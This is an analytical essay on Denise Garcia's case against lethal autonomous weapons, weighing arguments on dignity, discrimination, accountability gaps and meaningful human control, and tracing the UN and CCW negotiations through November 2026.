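Most weapons kill without recognising anyone's worth. A buried mine, for example, kills whoever steps on it. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) points out that nobody demands that a bullet or guided missile be respectful before it strikes, and calls it a category mistake to hold machines to a standard based on a human capacity. Soldiers also sometimes kill out of racism or hatred, which does not respect the victim's dignity.

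Leveringhaus rejects the usual reply that with a bomb or a bullet, a person decided to kill, because a person also decides to deploy an autonomous weapon. In his view, the machine determines only which of several enemy soldiers dies, and a person firing an artillery shell doesn't choose that either. People who fire conventional weapons also don't always think about the lives they take. He cites NATO's pilots in the Kosovo war, who released their bombs from 15,000 feet at coordinates they had received and never saw their targets. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that an autonomous weapon might even kill more quickly and with less suffering than an imprecise one.

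These comparisons weaken the claim that machines violate dignity in a new way, but they do less damage to the idea of moral discernment. Leveringhaus himself thinks that something is lost when a machine replaces a person at the moment of attack, because the person can refuse to carry out the order. Even the pilot at 15,000 feet has to decide whether to press the button, whereas nobody can change the decision once an autonomous weapon has selected someone.

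Leveringhaus does not think this makes autonomous weapons wrong in every case. An enemy soldier has no right to mercy, so removing the chance of mercy violates no duty owed to him, and saving enough other lives could outweigh the loss. Garcia would reject that trade-off, since she wants humans to make life-and-death decisions regardless of how many lives the weapons might save. But his argument explains why someone might agree with her that legal compliance is not enough, without accepting that a compliant weapon breaks the law.

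### Discrimination and privacy

Human Rights Watch's 2025 report sets out the rights case much more fully than any of Garcia's articles. The organisation co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, so the report is advocacy as well as research. It concludes that autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, and the principles of dignity and non-discrimination.

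The evidence on discrimination comes mostly from civilian AI. Researchers tested three commercial systems and found that each misjudged the gender of light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but the error rate for darker-skinned women exceeded 20% in one system and 34% in the other two. In another test, a model of a kind that could be used in a weapon would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that the person would move forward. Adding data only made the model more confident in its mistake. These results show how an acceptable average error rate can hide a much greater danger to some groups. They are weak evidence of how often a military system would make the same errors. IHL itself bans adverse distinction between people, so a weapon that failed in this way might not comply with IHL either.

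Privacy fits Garcia's claim better. Human Rights Watch expects developers to train and test these weapons on data from mass surveillance. Every attack could then comply with IHL even though the weapon's accuracy depended on a violation of human rights law. Human Rights Watch argues that such surveillance could never be justified, partly because developing a weapon that infringes so many other rights may not be a legitimate purpose for collecting data. That part of the argument assumes much of what the organisation tries to prove in the report's other chapters. The privacy objection also has little bearing on weapons that recognise only tanks or radar stations, because they need no personal data.

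### One unlawful strike

The right to a remedy requires states to prosecute serious violations and give reparations to victims. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone over farmland to hunt for enemy mortar crews. It finds three workers carrying irrigation pipes, matches them to its target profile and kills them. Assume a court would find the attack unlawful.

If the commander sent the drone to kill farm workers, he is guilty of murder and there is no accountability gap. If he meant to hit mortar crews, it is harder to hold him accountable. War crimes include intentionally targeting civilians and knowingly launching an attack that would harm them disproportionately, and he did neither. Prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, which makes a commander liable for crimes that he knew or should have known his subordinates would commit and that he failed to prevent or punish. Human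 Rights Watch thinks this doctrine fits badly because he could not predict the drone's mistake and cannot punish a machine. More fundamentally, the doctrine presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, which a drone cannot do.

Leveringhaus thinks this reasoning lets the commander off too easily. The commander may not have foreseen that the drone would attack these three workers, but he knew that it might do something unforeseen, and he released it over farmland anyway. Prosecutors would have a strong case that this was reckless if tests had shown that the software confused pipes with mortar tubes, and a weak one if it had passed realistic tests. Even recklessness may not be enough for a conviction. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, although other tribunals have sometimes accepted less. The subordinate who launched the drone on orders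 probably knew less about it than the commander, and would be even harder to convict.

The programmer may have written the recognition software years earlier and may never have heard of the village. Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compares blaming programmers to holding parents accountable for their children's actions "after they have left their care". The comparison understates programmers' responsibility, because they can test their product and warn buyers about its weaknesses. A programmer who concealed a failed test would be much more open to blame.

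The workers' families could try to sue the manufacturer. In the United States, a military contractor is generally immune from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A separate exception protects contractors from claims over force used in combat. Other countries have different rules, but the families would still need money, lawyers and access to secret software.

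The state can still be held responsible, because its armed forces launched the drone. Under the law of state responsibility, the attack counts as the state's own act, and the state owes reparation if the attack breached its international obligations, even if nobody proves that a particular officer had a guilty mind. Leveringhaus points to Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and was charged with murdering seventeen civilians. The United States paid compensation even though Bales had acted outside the chain of command. If a state compensates the victims of a soldier who disobeyed it, it has little excuse for refusing to do the same when it deliberately launches a machine.

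State responsibility is less secure in practice than this suggests. A state can pay victims voluntarily without admitting fault, and foreign victims can rarely sue it in its own courts or another country's. If everyone involved had acted reasonably, the government might also call the deaths an accident and deny that it had breached any obligation.

### Garcia's "responsibility vacuum"

Garcia introduced the idea of a "responsibility vacuum" in 2016 while discussing the law of state responsibility. She argued that the vacuum arises because no human takes the final decision, but that body of law does not require a human to have taken it. Her list of possible culprits, from the manufacturer to the subordinate, leaves out the state. Her argument therefore supports the claim of a gap in individual criminal guilt, but it does not show that the state escapes responsibility.

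She may have conflated the two because the same article deals with cyber attacks, in which it is often unclear who the attacker was. Autonomous weapons could raise that problem too. Leveringhaus expects them to suit covert operations, since they can enter enemy territory without a link to an operator. But the victims' difficulty is then finding out which state sent the weapon, and they would have the same difficulty with an unmarked missile.

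Even if the state pays compensation, it still matters when no individual can be held guilty. Human Rights Watch argues that accountability should deter future crimes and give victims the satisfaction of seeing someone punished. State compensation does not punish anyone. But a pilot who kills farm workers through an honest and reasonable mistake usually commits no crime either. Autonomous weapons therefore create an additional gap only when a person who did the same thing would have been guilty, and when no one can be shown to have been at fault in designing, testing or launching the machine.

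Garcia has since applied the argument more widely. In its account of her book, Northeastern Global News reported in 2023 that autonomous weapons "could weaken accountability", a milder claim than that they create an accountability vacuum. Garcia (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, mainly discusses decision-support systems, in which a person still approves the attack. She writes that the reasoning of many advanced systems is opaque, that their speed leaves less room for oversight, and that people may rely on them too readily. She says that determining responsibility for battlefield decisions "must remain a human function".

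This makes her case more relevant to current wars, but it complicates her objection to autonomous weapons. If an officer has a few seconds to approve a recommendation he cannot check, prosecutors can easily name the person who authorised the strike but may be unable to prove he was at fault. Requiring a human to approve each attack would not solve this problem unless that person had enough time and information to refuse.

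## Meaningful human control and the proposed ban

Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the kind of human decision they would consider sufficient in an attack. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British nongovernmental group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. In an April 2013 paper on British policy, the group argued that international law should require such control over every individual attack. Garcia credits the group in her 2015 essay for Ethics & International Affairs, where she describes three pillars of meaningful human control. The attacker must have information about the planned action, "with full knowledge of the target area and mission objectives". A human must deliberately consider whether to take lethal action. The people who evaluate the information for each attack must be accountable for it.

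Her version is stricter than the original. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) report in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that Article 36 had asked for "adequate" information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability. Full knowledge is a higher standard than adequate information, and an operator can take a positive action, such as pressing a button, without deliberating. Garcia's wording is closer to that of her own organisation, ICRAC, which in 2014 called for full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a way to call off the attack quickly.

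### Control in three cases

By 2015, at least 30 countries had missile defences that could fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft by themselves, because an attack may come too fast for people to respond. The crew sets the rules for firing, switches on the automatic mode, watches it work and can switch it off. They know which area they are defending and roughly what is likely to fly into it, so their information is probably adequate. They deliberate when they choose the settings, but nobody considers each missile separately. The officer who activated the system can answer for that choice.

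Missile defence roughly satisfies Article 36's wording, but it is doubtful whether it satisfies Garcia's, because the deliberation comes before anyone knows what the target will be. This matters little when the target is a missile with nobody inside, but a great deal when it is an aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre cite the American Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed their pilots. Garcia named Israel's Iron Dome as a famous military use of AI in an interview with Stening (2023), *New book anticipates a world of military robots*, but did not single it out for prohibition.

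A loitering munition that targets radars is harder to judge. It circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source. An air-defence radar is plainly a military target, but civilians may be near it when the munition finds it. ICRC (2026) researchers note that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against radars, missiles and warships, generally where there are no civilians.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) discusses a simpler weapon of this kind, an artillery shell that searches a set area for the heat of a vehicle engine and attacks the first match, which could be a school bus. The group thinks a commander can still exercise control if the area is small and fixed and the search is short, because she can then know what else is at risk. A loitering munition may search for hours, during which the enemy can park the radar beside an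 apartment block. The same munition might pass the information test during ten minutes over open sea but fail it during six hours over a city. Unless the munition has a link to an operator, nobody will consider the particular radar it attacks. Accountability is easier to establish, since an identifiable officer chose where and for how long the munition would search.

In the third case, software chooses the targets and an operator has a few seconds to approve each one. This is not an autonomous weapons system, because a person authorises every attack. But Article 36 had already described someone who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, likewise deny that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, without awareness, is substantive control. Such an operator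 fails the first two tests, and it is unfair to hold him accountable for a mistake he had no chance to notice.

An operator with little time to decide may still be in control, however. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft he cannot see, relying entirely on sensors and computers. They consider him in control because he knows enough about the situation and the missile to judge whether to fire. If they are right, a hurried operator's control depends mainly on whether he could recognise and reject a bad recommendation. An army could test this by adding false targets to an exercise and counting how many its operators approve.

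The hurried operator may well have less control than the crew of an automatic missile defence system. A treaty that prohibited only autonomous weapons would not affect him, while a rule requiring meaningful human control over every attack would.

### What "meaningful" requires

Article 36 deliberately left the meaning of "meaningful human control" open. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, presents the phrase as a way to structure the discussion. His list of elements includes predictable technology as well as accurate information, timely human action and accountability. Leaving the meaning open helped governments with different views use the same words, but Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition the phrase could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase".

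They also identify a disagreement about the legal purpose of meaningful human control. Some see it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with the existing laws of war. Others take the "maximalist" view that it is a separate requirement, so a weapon without it would be illegal even if it met every other rule. Garcia sounds like the first group when she links the information pillar to the duty of precaution. But she also holds that compliance is not enough to justify autonomous weapons, which requires the maximalist view.

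Horowitz and Scharre think ICRAC's standard is unrealistic because soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock. The first point is a fair objection to the word "full", including in Garcia's version. The second is weaker because a person who throws a rock has already chosen the target, and the rock lands within seconds. A loitering munition may fly for hours before it selects a target, so the ability to recall it matters much more.

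Meaningful human control, by their own definition, requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and properly tested weapons with trained operators. A commander could meet all these requirements and still let a weapon select its own targets within limits he understands. Garcia could not accept this when the targets are people.

### Preventive security governance

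Garcia calls her remedy "preventive security governance", which she defines in the 2016 article as codifying specific or new global norms, drawn from existing international law, where rules are missing or imprecise. The purpose is to let states know what behaviour to expect from one another before a weapon causes harm. She observes that theorists have developed prevention further in environmental policy than in security. She gives scientists and other expert groups a large role because governments need help to understand unfamiliar technology. She thinks governments also have a selfish reason to take part, since each country's security depends partly on limits to everyone's weapons.

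Garcia wants a preventive ban on autonomous weapons, but she is inconsistent about what it should cover. In the 2016 article, she reports that ICRAC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organisations, want to prohibit both defensive and offensive systems. Later in the article, she endorses a treaty against lethal autonomous technologies without distinguishing between the two. Yet she closes by urging a ban on "offensive" systems beyond meaningful human control, as AI researchers had done in their July 2015 open letter. In a 2015 article for Global Policy, she had called a ban on offensive killer robots the "vital first step", so she may have seen the narrower treaty as the start of a wider one. Garcia (2021) quotes the researchers' wording again in *Artificial Intelligence Wars*.

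The narrower ban is more practical, because dozens of countries are unlikely to give up their missile defences. It also partly answers Callender (2017), who stresses in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* that autonomous systems would often do better than humans in defensive roles. But it fits Garcia's moral argument badly. South Korea's sentry robot is defensive, yet in automatic mode it would kill people without a human decision, while the radar hunter is offensive but mostly destroys equipment. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would better fit what she says about human dignity.

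Critics see the campaigners' changing demands as a retreat. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* includes the complaint that campaigners pressed for a total ban, then a ban on offensive weapons only, and now a requirement of human control. That sequence oversimplifies the history, because Article 36 called for a ban in 2012 and by April 2013 had combined that call with a demand for meaningful human control.

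### Why she wanted the United States to lead

Garcia (2014), in *The Case Against Killer Robots*, urged the United States to lead the drafting of a treaty that would ban killer robots and regulate other autonomous systems. She wrote that the Pentagon was planning to reduce human control over unmanned weapons gradually until 2036, when humans would be completely out of the loop. She argued first that the country would gain "a great deal of moral legitimacy" (quoted in Gizmodo), as it had from helping to create the Biological Weapons Convention.

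Her other argument appealed to American self-interest. The United States might be ahead, but it could lose its battlefield advantages as the technology spread. She used drones to show how fast that could happen. In 2012, 76 countries had some kind of drone and 16 had armed ones. In the Global Policy article, Garcia expected autonomous weapons to reach hostile armed groups and tyrants as well as other states. She believed that only the United States was strong enough to stop this, and that it had little time to do so.

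The prediction about proliferation has held up fairly well, since both Russia and Ukraine now use drones that can find their own targets. This does not show that a treaty would have prevented it. Armed groups do not sign treaties, and a government that expects its enemies to cheat may want the weapons more. A ban could still slow the spread by stopping states from making, exporting or giving away complete systems, which are harder for an armed group to build than to buy. It would do much less to limit software that a skilled group can adapt from civilian products.

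The Biological Weapons Convention is also a mixed example. It made germ weapons disreputable, but the Soviet Union joined it and secretly kept a large programme. A country that gives up a weapon to set an example needs either a way to detect cheating or confidence that it can manage without the weapon.

Garcia repeated the appeal in 2021, when she asked President Biden to make the United States the "champion state" for a cooperative approach to AI. She was responding to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had urged the country to compete with its rivals. She compared its advice to the thinking that produced 70,000 nuclear weapons in the Cold War. American governments have not taken up the role.

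### Whether a ban could work

One reason to doubt a ban is that the technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. For example, the software a delivery drone uses to avoid pedestrians could also help an armed drone find people. A treaty cannot sensibly outlaw object recognition or the commercial chips that run it. Garcia's proposal partly avoids this problem because it would prohibit delegating the decision to kill to machines, which leaves civilian research alone. But governments would then have to detect how an army uses the software, and they cannot do that by controlling what it buys.

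Autonomy also grows in small steps. Suppose an army installs software that steers a drone through jamming towards a truck its operator has chosen. The next version finds the truck again after it passes behind trees. A third version attacks a similar truck if the first has gone. This version selects a target, though nobody may have decided to build an autonomous weapon. Lawmakers can draw a line on a gradual scale, as they do with speed limits, but they should define the prohibited function carefully, and a state could still cross the line in a routine update.

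Verification is harder. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones may look identical even though only one needs an operator's approval to attack. The owner can also change the software after the inspector leaves. Investigators sometimes recover code from wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, and a treaty could require armies to keep records of each attack. Both methods work mainly after an attack, and a government could falsify its records.

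Anderson and Waxman would rather adapt the existing laws of war. In their article for The New Republic, they accept that autonomous weapons may need special regulation, but call it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knows what benefits it might bring. Their approach can treat a warship's missile defence differently from a drone that hunts people in a city, and a government can adopt it without waiting for its rivals to agree. Its weakness is that it relies on governments to examine their own weapons, which is why Garcia distrusts legal reviews.

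Garcia's remedy also starts from existing law, so the two sides disagree more about the result than the method. She would prohibit even a weapon that passed a careful review.

### Precedents for banning a weapon early

Garcia gives expanding bullets, banned in 1899, and blinding lasers, banned in 1998 when the prohibition took effect, as examples of weapons that states prohibited in advance. British troops had already used expanding bullets in colonial wars, so the first ban was not really preventive. Blinding lasers are a better example, since states banned them before any army had used them widely.

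She acknowledges that both bans concerned the injury a weapon causes. An autonomous drone may carry an ordinary explosive and cause ordinary wounds, so the reasoning behind those bans does not directly apply to it. Armies also had other ways to do what blinding lasers would have done. Autonomy lets a drone keep attacking when the enemy jams its link to the operator, and that ability is hard to replace.

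Writing for Global Challenges in 2019, Garcia also cited the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Both weapons were in wide use before the bans, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The treaties show that willing states can create a rule without the major powers, but they give less reason to expect that such a rule would restrain the countries most able to build autonomous weapons.

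Garcia admits that "History works against preventive norm making." Technology usually moves faster than diplomacy, and treaty campaigns depend on evidence of harm, which a preventive campaign cannot have. The war in Ukraine has begun to provide that evidence, but it has also made a ban harder to obtain by showing governments how useful the weapons are.

### Garcia's emphasis in 2025

Garcia's December 2025 chapter for the Global Challenges Foundation, in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, emphasizes different recommendations: confidence-building measures, more transparency, legal accountability, technical safeguards and oversight that includes people outside government. States keep their military AI secret, so their rivals assume the worst and build more of it themselves. Confidence-building measures address this danger. She also wants "responsibility by design", in which developers build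 legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and maintain them throughout its use.

These measures are easier to agree on than a ban, and states could adopt many of them without a treaty. The change partly reflects the chapter's main subject, which is software that advises commanders. She still criticises voluntary principles because countries face no penalty for ignoring them, and she describes the Geneva talks as an effort to create a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

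The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The major military powers take part, but any of them can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly could act by a two-thirds majority, but Garcia concedes that this "may fail to get the major military powers' buy-in".

Garcia supports her account of growing interest with two General Assembly resolutions. She gives 164 votes in favour of the first, on autonomous weapons, and 165 to two for the second, on military AI. Both counts come from votes on drafts in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and the second vote took place on 6 November 2024. When the full Assembly adopted the resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, 152 states voted for it. That was still a very large majority, but voting to discuss a problem does not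 commit a state to joining a treaty.

### The decision in Geneva

On 2 December 2024, the Assembly went further and called for informal talks in New York the following year, as Klare (2024) explains in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Officials from 96 countries attended the talks on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

The main negotiations stayed in Geneva. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that 128 countries there agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Diplomats had discussed the definition for years, and the text settled it, at least formally. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down", but said a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

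On 21 November 2026, the convention's members agreed to hold further talks and develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, Reuters reported, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Garcia had hoped the United States would lead the ban.
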